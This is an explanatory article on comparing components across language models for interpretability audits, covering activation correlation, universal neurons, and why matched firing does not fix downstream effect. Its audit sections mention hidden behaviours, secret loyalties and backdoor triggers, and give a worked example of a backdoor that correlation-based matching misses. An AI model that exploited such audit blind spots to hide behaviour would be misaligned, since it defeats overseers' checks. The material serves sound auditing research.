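# Components that fire on the same inputs but affect the output differently: how to test equivalence when comparing and auditing models

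## What a component reads, what it writes, and why audits compare them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers divide a network into components, such as neurons, attention heads, or features extracted with a second network. They often want to match components across models, for example between a language model and a fine-tuned version of it, which has been trained further on a narrower set of examples. A common method is to pair components that are active on the same inputs. Paired components may do the same job or opposite jobs, because one set of weights determines when a component is active and a different set determines how it affects the output.

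### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's AI assistants, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer of the network then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes each layer as reading from it and writing to it. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a matrix of input weights, and it writes by adding a vector produced by a matrix of output weights.

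Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the total into a single sum:

stream after layer L = starting vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

The attention part of a layer moves information between token positions. The layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) contains the neurons and processes each position separately.

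Because layers only add to the residual stream, an analyst can split the final vector into each component's contribution. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. A layer near the top can therefore read what a layer near the bottom wrote, even if the layers between them did not use it. How strongly it responds depends on the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.

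The model turns the final residual stream vector into a prediction using its unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's logit, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) call its "pre-softmax score" in *Diff Mining*. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and every component that writes to the stream contributes a share. However, a normalisation step rescales the vector before the unembedding, so the shares add up exactly only for a given value of that scale.

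### Neurons, heads and latents

A neuron has input weights w, a bias b and output weights v. When the vector x arrives, the neuron's activation is

a = σ(w · x + b)

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The neuron then adds a × v to the stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, divide the neuron's weights along the same line: the input weights govern which inputs activate it, and the output weights govern its effects downstream. The terms "read side" and "write side" extend this division to every kind of component. The read side is whatever determines when the component fires, together with its record of activations on data. The write side is the vector it adds when it fires, together with everything that follows from the addition.

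The architecture doesn't tie v to w, so two neurons with the same input weights would fire on exactly the same tokens but could have opposite effects on the stream. Suppose a neuron fires when the stream already points strongly in some direction. It amplifies that direction if v points the same way and erases it if v points the opposite way. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons whose input and output weights have a very negative cosine similarity (a measure that runs from 1 for vectors pointing the same way to −1 for opposite ones), and they suggest that such neurons may be clearing old information out of the stream.

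Attention heads have a similar division. A head's query and key weights determine which earlier tokens it uses. Its value and output weights determine what it takes from those tokens and how it writes the result, and they can change without affecting which tokens the head uses.

Single neurons are often awkward units to study, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, the same neuron fires on Korean text, on scholarly citations, on HTTP requests and on dialogue in English. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which redescribes an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

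x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each entry is a latent, or feature. The number fᵢ is its activation on the input at hand, and dᵢ, a vector of length one, is its decoder direction. The vector c is a constant. To find the activation, the autoencoder compares x with the latent's encoder direction eᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ)

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, so nearly all the fᵢ are zero on any one token.

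A latent is thus structured like a neuron, with the encoder direction in place of input weights and the decoder direction in place of output weights. For audits, an important difference is that a neuron's output weights are part of the model, while a decoder direction is part of a description fitted to the model using only activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training procedure doesn't use a latent's effects on the model's output, so they can use those effects afterwards to check the latents they found.

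People usually name latents by the inputs that activate them. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines that gather the inputs on which a latent is most active and infer a concept from them. One could equally name a latent by the tokens whose logits it raises. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose and raises the logits of nouns such as "denominator". Someone might label it "the word *the* in mathematics" based on its firing, or "a mathematical noun comes next" based on its effects. Both labels are correct, but the first omits the latent's effect on the output and the second omits the input it fires on.

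### Two components that fire together and push apart

Suppose two components, A and B, in the same model or in different ones, both have the activations 0, 0, 2, 0, 3 on a five-token text. Each unit of A's activation raises the logit of a refusal token, such as an opening "Sorry", by 2, while each unit of B's activation lowers it by 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
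| Activation of A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Activation of B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A's effect on the refusal logit | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 | +6 |
| B's effect on the refusal logit | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −6 |

The standard measure of agreement in firing is activation correlation, the Pearson correlation between two components' activations over the same tokens. Both lists have a mean of 1, so the deviations from the mean are −1, −1, 1, −1 and 2 for each component. The products of the paired deviations sum to 8. Dividing by the product of the two root sums of squares, √8 × √8, gives a correlation of 1. The calculation does not use the output weights, so testing on a longer text would not reveal the difference between A and B if they kept firing together.

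The difference in output is large. Suppose that, with neither component contributing, the model would give the refusal token a probability of 10 per cent after the fifth token. Adding 6 to its logit and leaving the other logits unchanged raises the probability to about 98 per cent. Subtracting 6 reduces it to about 0.03 per cent.

These figures assume that A and B write in the last layer, where only the unembedding follows, and they ignore the normalisation step. A component in a middle layer has a direct effect and also an indirect one, through every later layer that responds to what it wrote.

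### Four things that "the same feature" can mean

A researcher who calls A and B the same feature could mean that they fire on the same inputs, write the same direction, have the same downstream effect, or play the same role in some behaviour. Each of these can be true to a degree, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

*Same firing* means that the two components are active on the same tokens, in similar proportions. A and B satisfy this perfectly.

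Two components have the *same written direction* if the vectors they add to the residual stream point the same way. Components can have the same effect on one logit and still write in different directions, as a two-dimensional stream shows. Suppose the refusal token's row in the unembedding matrix is (1, 0). If A writes (2, 1) per unit of activation and B writes (−2, 1), their dot products with that row are 2 and −2, as in the example, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.6. A third component, C, writes (2, −4). It raises the refusal logit by 2 per unit, just as A does, but its vector is perpendicular to A's. A test of the refusal token alone would not distinguish A from C, although they have different effects on the second dimension and on whatever reads it.

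Two components have the *same downstream effect* if changing either by the same amount changes later activations, or the output, in the same way. Components that write identical directions can still differ in downstream effect if they are in different models. For example, fine-tuning may have altered the later layers so that a direction that used to cause a refusal now has no effect. Researchers measure downstream effects with three common interventions on the running model. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to a reference value. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run or another model.

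*Same role in the behaviour* is the most demanding claim, because it depends on everything else the model is doing. Two components can have the same effect on a logit even though the model's answer depends on only one of them. For example, consider two models that always choose the token with the highest logit, each with a component that adds 6 to the refusal token's logit. In the first model, the refusal token would be 4 below the highest other token without component A, so A puts it 2 ahead and the model refuses. In the second model, the refusal token is already 10 ahead without the component, so the model would still refuse if the component were removed.

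Published definitions of sameness often cover more than a single pair of components. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish whether two networks compute the same function, whether they use the same steps, whether their representations hold the same information, and whether they contain the same specialised parts. A claim that two models "share" a feature can be ambiguous between these levels, just as it can between the four meanings above, so it is useful to check what was measured.

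### Why auditors want to reuse old findings

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. An auditor might look for a secret loyalty, a habit of flattering the user, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An auditor who only talks to the model may miss these behaviours. Kocher and colleagues observe that an auditor who relies on test scenarios has to think of the right ones, which is hard when the behaviour is subtle and depends on context.

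Model diffing narrows the search by comparing the internals of two models, usually before and after fine-tuning, to find what changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compare this to how programmers review software by reading the changes since the last version, and they trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Kocher and colleagues give a reason to expect it to work. Fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, so they hypothesise that it mostly shifts the weight among behaviours the model already had. If they are right, most of the model will look familiar, but the changes that matter may lie in how it uses the familiar parts. Barez and colleagues accordingly count as a difference any feature that only one model has and any change in how the two models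 use the features they share.

A dictionary can contain millions of latents. Labelling them takes work, and finding out how even one of them affects the model's behaviour takes much more. An auditor who can match a component in a new model to one that colleagues have already studied would therefore like to reuse their results. Sheshadri and colleagues do something similar in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours for auditors to discover. One of the tools they try is a sparse autoencoder made for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which they apply, with its existing explanations of what each latent represents, to models they fine-tuned from Llama. The decoder directions are then the same before and after fine-tuning, even if the layers that respond to them have changed.

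If two latents fire on the same inputs, an auditor can reuse a label such as "requests for dangerous instructions", because it only describes when a latent fires. A safety finding such as "without this component the model stops refusing" concerns the component's downstream effect and role, which a match in firing doesn't establish. Suppose earlier analysts established this finding for A, and an auditor of the fine-tuned model finds B, whose activations have a correlation of 1 with A's. If the auditor copies the finding to B, they will be citing B as evidence that the refusal mechanism survived fine-tuning, even though B lowers the refusal logit by 6 on the same token where A raised it by 6.

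## Matching components by when they fire

Activation correlation lets an auditor match components using only text and recorded activations. The method began with image classifiers. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design from different random starting weights and correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another. They chose correlation because it ignores scale, so a unit whose activations are always double another's still counts as a perfect match. Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024, and later studies have built on their version.

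### From recorded activations to a match

Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT2 models trained from five different random seeds, which set the starting weights. They ran every model on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. They recorded how active each neuron was on every token except padding, line breaks and the marker that opens a text.

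Models from one family split text into the same tokens, so their activations line up by position. For models with different tokenizers, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) averages each neuron's activations over the text between consecutive token boundaries shared by both tokenizers.

The next step is to correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. For neurons i and j with activations aᵢ and aⱼ, means μᵢ and μⱼ, and standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, the correlation is

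ρ(i, j) = E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where E is the average over all tokens. GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, so one pair of models yields about 9.7 billion correlations. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes. Gurnee and colleagues instead kept running totals of the activations, their squares and their products, which are enough to work out every correlation at the end.

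They then took each neuron's highest correlation in the other model as its best match. The best of 98,304 candidates will look fairly good even where no real counterpart exists, so they needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer and replaces its neurons with random mixtures of them. A mixture draws on the same information as the neurons, but it has no particular reason to line up with neuron i. The excess correlation of neuron i is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the other models m:

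excess(i) = average over m of [max ρ(i, neuron in m) − max ρ(i, mixture in m)]

For example, a neuron whose best correlations average 0.79 against a baseline of 0.23 has an excess of 0.56. If another neuron has the same average but a baseline of 0.40, because many mixtures in the other model also track what it responds to, its excess is 0.39.

In another baseline, Dravid and colleagues shuffle the token positions in one of the two models, which shows how many matches arise when the models are effectively processing different text. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compare dictionary latents in *SharedSAE* and shuffle each latent with others that the model uses about equally often. Their shuffled pairs have correlations of about zero, so similar frequency of use can't explain the agreement they find.

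The last step is to choose a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, but concede that there is "no principled threshold".

### How many neurons match

In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) passed, although Gurnee and colleagues give a summary figure of 1.23 per cent. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16 per cent in GPT2-small. Neurons that matched well in one of the other seeds usually matched well in all of them. A neuron and its best match also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

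Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear trigger. Some fire on one word, some on a single letter and words beginning with it, and some whenever the previous token contains a comma. Others respond to a position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic such as places in Canada. These all describe what makes a neuron fire. The researchers call a matched pair a simple case of two subnetworks computing the same output, but that output is the activation of the neuron where the subnetwork ends.

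### Prediction and suppression neurons

After studying neurons' activations, Gurnee and colleagues examined their output weights to find out what the neurons do when they fire. They reasoned that some neurons are better understood as carrying out an action than as representing something in the input, and compared these to motor neurons. They multiplied the unembedding matrix by each neuron's output weights to approximate the neuron's effect on every token's logit.

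Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers belong to one of three types. A *prediction neuron* raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged; one example raises the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A *suppression neuron* lowers the logits of such a set, for instance tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A *partition neuron* splits the whole vocabulary, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

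Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so a neuron that lowers the logits of years is most active just before a year. The same model also has prediction neurons for years, which raise those logits. Someone labelling neurons by when they fire could label both types "a year is likely next", despite their opposite effects. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the two types work as an ensemble, combining many neurons with partly independent errors to better calibrate the estimate of whether a year comes next. They don't report how closely the activations of the two types correlate.

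They also don't measure whether matched neurons in different models have similar output weights. They compare individual neurons' output weights only within a model, to look for duplicates. Across models they compare only summary statistics, which show that all five seeds have similar proportions of prediction and suppression neurons at similar depths. A prediction neuron's best match in another seed may still not be a prediction neuron. Because the five models share a vocabulary, this could have been checked by correlating the two neurons' logit effects for every matched pair. Without that check, the 1,253 neurons are evidence only that neurons in different models fire on similar inputs.

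Even that check would miss some effects. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has very large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the model became less certain of its prediction, while the ranking of tokens stayed much the same. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explain how such *entropy neurons* work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The neurons write in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, but this lengthens the residual stream vector. The final normalisation step then shrinks all the logits together. Stolfo and colleagues set six of these neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average activation, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. For some of the neurons, holding the scale fixed removed most of the effect on the model's loss, its average prediction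 error.

### When universal neurons appear, and what removing them does

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the matching at three points in the training of five GPT-2 Small models, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal under three thresholds of excess correlation.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
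|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most universal neurons were already present a quarter of the way through training, and over 80 per cent of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The number of universal neurons depends much more on the threshold than on the checkpoint, roughly halving with each 0.1 increase in the threshold. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 4.16 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small, because Nandan and colleagues score each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four.

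They also set the universal neurons to zero and measured how the model's predictions changed. The loss rose, and so did the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first layer was by far the most sensitive. Surprisingly, zeroing all the other neurons, around 94 per cent of the total, reportedly changed very little.

In a better-controlled version, Dravid and colleagues removed 2,672 neurons from Pythia-160M that had matches in a GPT-2 model. For comparison, they removed the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers, using five different samples. Removing the matched neurons damaged the model's predictions more.

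Both experiments indicate that neurons with counterparts elsewhere matter to the model that contains them, but neither tests whether the counterparts do the same thing. The researchers removed neurons in groups, within one model at a time, and measured the effect with KL divergence, which is never negative and so doesn't show which way the predictions moved. In the earlier example, component A raises the refusal logit and component B lowers it, but removing either one would increase the KL divergence.

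### Larger models have more matches but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in language models of up to about 30 billion parameters. They call two neurons Rosetta Neurons if each is the other's best match. The number of matches grows as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the neurons multiplies the matches by only about 1.4 to 1.6. Between two seeds of the smallest Pythia model they tested, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17 per cent) matched. Between two seeds of Pythia-410M, 5,178 of 98,304 (5 per cent) did. An auditor who matches single neurons in a large model will probably find that most of them have no partner.

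Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features get a neuron nearly to themselves in every model, while the rest share neurons in combinations that differ from one model to the next. In an idealised version, a matched neuron's activation is the sum of a shared feature and a mixture peculiar to its own model. If the shared part has s times the variance of the mixture in both models, the correlation between the two neurons is

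ρ = s / (1 + s)

A correlation of 0.8 then means s = 4, so a fifth of each neuron's variance is not shared with its partner. At a correlation of 0.5, half is not shared.

The matching rule has a large influence on the count. For Pythia-160M, Dravid and colleagues found 3,156 matches among 36,864 neurons (8.6 per cent), while Gurnee and colleagues found 1.26 per cent. The studies used different text and numbers of seeds, but their rules also differ. Dravid and colleagues match two neurons when each is the other's best match, which can happen even at a low correlation. Some pairs meet this rule by chance, since Dravid and colleagues still found between 20 and 100 matches per pair of models after shuffling token positions.

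### One partner or several

Li and colleagues had already noticed that the result of matching depends on whether two units may share a partner. If each unit is matched to the one it correlates with most, several units in one network can be matched to the same unit in the other. A one-to-one assignment that maximises total correlation prevents this but can force bad pairs. Suppose one network represents faces with six units and another with five. Five pairs may be good, but the sixth unit is paired with whatever remains, which could be almost unrelated to faces. An auditor might then report that a component has changed beyond recognition when the other model only uses fewer units to represent faces.

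Language models have the same problem, as Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons within a single model. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries have it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), the latents whose matches worsen most under one-to-one pairing are those whose closest counterpart is already paired with another latent. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compares groups of neurons instead of single neurons, looking for groups in two networks whose activations span the same space.

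Requiring matches to be mutual can raise the median correlation, even though the rule looks stricter, because it drops components without a clear counterpart. Ognev and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model from different seeds. The median correlation was 0.77 when every latent took its best match and 0.87 when they kept only mutual best matches. Between dictionaries for different models, the median best-match correlation was only about 0.45.

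Components can also be compared without running any text, using their encoder directions or, for neurons, their input weights. But firing also depends on the activations these weights receive, so two encoder directions can produce identical firing if they differ only along a direction in which the model's activations never vary. In *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches latents in neighbouring layers without any data, encoder directions alone gave poor matches, while decoder directions alone did about as well as both together. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as shared only if both directions are similar enough.

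### Rare firing and shared zeros

Latents are inactive on almost every token, and these zeros affect the correlation between their activations. Suppose two latents fire on the same two tokens of a 100-token text, one with activations of 2 and 3 and the other with 3 and 2. Their correlation is −1 over the two active tokens but 0.92 over all 100. With 98 shared zeros, the correlation mostly reflects whether the latents fire on the same tokens and is a poor measure of whether they agree on strength.

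Leaving out the zeros causes the opposite error. Suppose one latent fires on 10 tokens out of 1,000, another fires on those 10 and 90 more, and both have an activation of 1 whenever they fire. Their activations are identical on the tokens where both fire, but their correlation over all 1,000 tokens is only 0.30. Ognev and colleagues keep the zeros because the latents really do disagree on tokens where only one of them fires.

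The method itself produces some shared zeros. Ognev and colleagues built one dictionary for four models. During part of its training, a joint selection across the models determines which 128 latents may be active at each position, so all other latents are zero in every model. The researchers measured a median correlation of 0.90 with joint selection and 0.79 when they selected latents separately for each model.

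Components that fire rarely are the hardest to match. If a latent fires once in the sample, any latent that happens to fire only on that token will correlate with it perfectly. Ognev and colleagues therefore require at least ten firings. Among the latents that met this threshold, those with correlations near zero were mostly rare. Their median was 76 firings in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 for latents with correlations above 0.5. The near-zero group made up 3.4 per cent of the latents but only 0.1 per cent of all firings, so it would barely affect an average weighted by use.

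The size of the sample also limits which components can be matched. A component that fires once in a million tokens would fire about 100 times in the text Gurnee and colleagues used, about 5 times in the text Nandan and colleagues used, and probably not at all in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

### Agreement on common text, disagreement on the inputs that matter

A correlation between two components describes how they fire on one body of text, and it may not hold on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that neurons in BERT, an older language model, seemed to encode a single simple concept on one dataset, but the pattern changed with the dataset. The paper recommends testing on several datasets.

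Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, one with a match in another model and one without. Both neurons responded most strongly to passages in the Pile related to JavaScript. The researchers then used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six programming languages, and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of JavaScript functions that were selected with the share of selected functions that were JavaScript. The matched neuron scored 0.98 and the unmatched one 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected by chance. The unmatched neuron also responded to PHP and other web code, which its top passages in the Pile hadn't shown.

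The matches can also change while their number stays nearly the same. When Dravid and colleagues matched two image models on generated pictures instead of photographs, they found 93 per cent as many pairs. Only about 80 per cent of all the pairs found with either kind of image were found with both.

Near-duplicate neurons may have the same kind of hidden difference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different sets of rarer ones. They support this by noting that very few duplicates have nearly identical weights.

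The problem is especially serious in an audit, because the inputs of interest may be a tiny fraction of any ordinary corpus. Suppose components D and E both fire, with an activation of 1, on the same 10,000 tokens of a million-token corpus. D also fires on 20 tokens that belong to a backdoor trigger, and E doesn't. The auditor then builds a test set of 200 tokens, including 20 trigger tokens and 20 ordinary tokens on which both components fire.

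| Text | Tokens | D fires | E fires | Both fire | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 1,000,000 | 10,020 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.999 |
| Audit set | 200 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.67 |

On the ordinary corpus, the trigger lowers the correlation by only 0.001, which no threshold in use would detect. Even on the audit set, a correlation of 0.67 might pass as a reasonable match, although the two components disagree on every trigger token. Listing the tokens on which D and E differ most would expose the problem in either text, but only because both contain the trigger. An auditor searching for an unknown backdoor can't be sure that their text contains it.

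## Working out what a firing match leaves open

In a small example network, two coordinates of the activation vector are equal on every text, and the output copies the second. An analyst records the first coordinate and the output, then fits a linear probe, here a straight line that predicts the output from the recorded coordinate. The line fits perfectly with a slope of 1, so the analyst expects that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. The edit leaves the output unchanged, because the output depends only on the second coordinate. Recording more text wouldn't correct the prediction, since the two coordinates would still always match.

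Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* as part of a wider argument about sparse autoencoder latents. Researchers usually choose latents whose activations track some behaviour, then steer or ablate them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues show that how a latent's activations track a behaviour does not, in general, determine what steering or ablating the latent will do.

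### What activations and outputs leave undetermined

The quantity they want to know is the first-order effect of an edit, which they call its attribution. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) the output, and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to H. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of H changes. The first-order effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

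where E is the average over prompts. Steering adds the same multiple of a decoder direction d on every prompt, so α is that multiple times the average slope of the output along d. Ablation subtracts the latent's activation times d, so the edit varies from prompt to prompt. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives ∇F for a prompt. In the example of the duplicated coordinate, the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so α = 0.

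The non-identification proposition applies to any statistic that an analyst could compute from a record of activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in means or a probe's slope. If the average edit is not a linear combination of the differences between the recorded activation vectors, the record is compatible with every possible first-order effect, positive or negative.

The duplicated coordinate shows why. Every recorded vector has x₁ = x₂, so all the differences lie along the diagonal (1, 1). Now consider the output functions

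Fₜ(x) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

where t can be any number. The bracket is zero on every recorded vector, so all these functions produce the same record. But adding 1 to the first coordinate changes the output by t. If t is 1, the output rises by 1, as the probe predicted. If t is 0, nothing happens, and if t is −5, the output falls by 5. These are the effects of the full edit as well as its first-order effects, so the ambiguity doesn't come from the approximation.

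The proposition assumes that the output changes smoothly with the activations and that the average edit goes outside the directions that the record covers. It also assumes that the analyst can't rule out functions like Fₜ in advance. Formally, adding a linear term to any function under consideration must give another function under consideration. An analyst who already knew that the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate could rule out every t except 0. If the activations varied freely in every direction, no edit could go outside the directions covered, so the proposition would leave nothing open.

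Guo and colleagues' groups of comparable prompts contain at most 11 prompts each, so the differences among a group's activation vectors cover at most 10 dimensions, while the models' activations have hundreds or thousands at every token position. In the experiments, the median share of a steering edit's length that lay outside the dimensions covered by the prompts was more than 99.9 per cent. A larger sample would cover more dimensions, so this figure describes the samples and not everything the models could produce.

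### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

To predict the effect of an edit from a probe, an analyst multiplies the probe's slope by the average change that the edit makes to the activation the probe reads. If ρ is this prediction, Guo and colleagues prove that its gap from the first-order effect is exactly

ρ − α = s + c − e

The *Stein residual*, s, arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the output function at those prompts. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations (plus a constant), or if the activations are Gaussian and vary in every direction.

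The *omitted-variable term*, c, arises because other coordinates vary with the probed one in the data but stay fixed during the edit. It is zero if the edit changes the activations in the same pattern as in the data, or if the difference between the two patterns has no effect on the output on average.

The *edit-gradient covariance*, e, arises when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together across prompts. It is zero if the edit is the same on every prompt, as in steering.

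Guo and colleagues give a small example of each.

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | First-order effect α | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| (X, X) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 |

In the last row, setting the activation to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, so the real average change is −0.5. The probe happens to give this value, while the first-order effect is twice as large. The identity compares a probe only with the first-order effect, which can itself be a poor estimate of what a large edit does.

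### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks include naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern and doing two-digit arithmetic. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and number of tokens, because otherwise a probe would mostly pick up differences in answer and prompt length.

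Guo and colleagues chose latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for dependence between latents and uses only activations and outputs. For these latents, the median ratio of the first-order effect of steering to the probe's slope was 2.8 to 4.6 per cent, depending on the model. Noise in the slopes can't explain such low ratios. When they simulated data in which the true slope equalled the first-order effect, the median ratio was higher than the observed one in all 20,000 simulations for each model.

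How often a probe gets the direction wrong is harder to estimate. The slope and the first-order effect had opposite signs for 22 to 36 per cent of the selected latents, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Both quantities differed reliably from zero in 141 cases, and they had opposite signs in 27 of those (19 per cent).

The researchers then checked the first-order effects by intervening on the models. They steered with the latents that had the largest probe slopes, using a small change of a quarter of a standard deviation of each latent's score. The first-order effect had the same sign as the measured change in all 380 combinations of latent and task, and its size matched almost exactly. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large.

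They also ablated the FDFI latents one at a time. The gradient on each prompt gave the correct sign in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where the output changed, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe scored below chance because it reads only the last token of the prompt. It predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a miss. Probes that read an average over the whole prompt avoided nearly all of these zeros, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

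For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 34.9 per cent to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked one raised the probability only to 35.3 per cent. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent, even though that edit was a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, close to the measured changes of 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to beat FDFI, so it does not show how often this happens.

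### Where the gradient estimate breaks down

A gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change. Guo and colleagues tested larger changes by steering each latent in proportion to its highest activation on the evaluation prompts. When they steered by an amount equal to that maximum, the gradient's first-order estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 per cent of the FDFI latents. At five times the maximum, the share rose to 65 to 74 per cent. Steering this strongly also changed the model's top answer in 30 to 68 per cent of cases, so an auditor who steers hard enough to change a model's answers may well be outside the range in which the gradient is reliable.

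The estimate can also fail when researchers patch activations from one prompt into another. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. They trace most of it to nonlinearity in the layers after the patched component. If δ is the change to the activation and M the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the leading error is

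½ δ · Mδ

which takes one further backward pass to compute. Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate and might reverse its sign. In GPT-2, for instance, the gradient underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th when it should have been 7th. The head's score was 1.32, and adding the correction moved it up to 12th.

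### From one latent to a matched pair

The proposition is about scores that link a latent to a behaviour within one model. An auditor who matches components across models has a different kind of record, usually one without outputs, so one more step is needed.

Suppose component A in one model and component B in another have an activation correlation of 1, and the two models give identical outputs on every text in the corpus. Suppose we then add a term to the later layers of the second model, like the one in Fₜ, that is zero for every activation vector the corpus produces. B's activations come from earlier layers, so the correlation is still 1, and the outputs on the corpus don't change either. But if ablating or steering B moves the activations outside the directions covered by the corpus, the effect on the output can now be anything. The recorded activations and outputs are therefore compatible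 with B having the same effect as A, the opposite effect or none. The same reasoning applies to measures that compare whole representations, since they too use only recorded activations.

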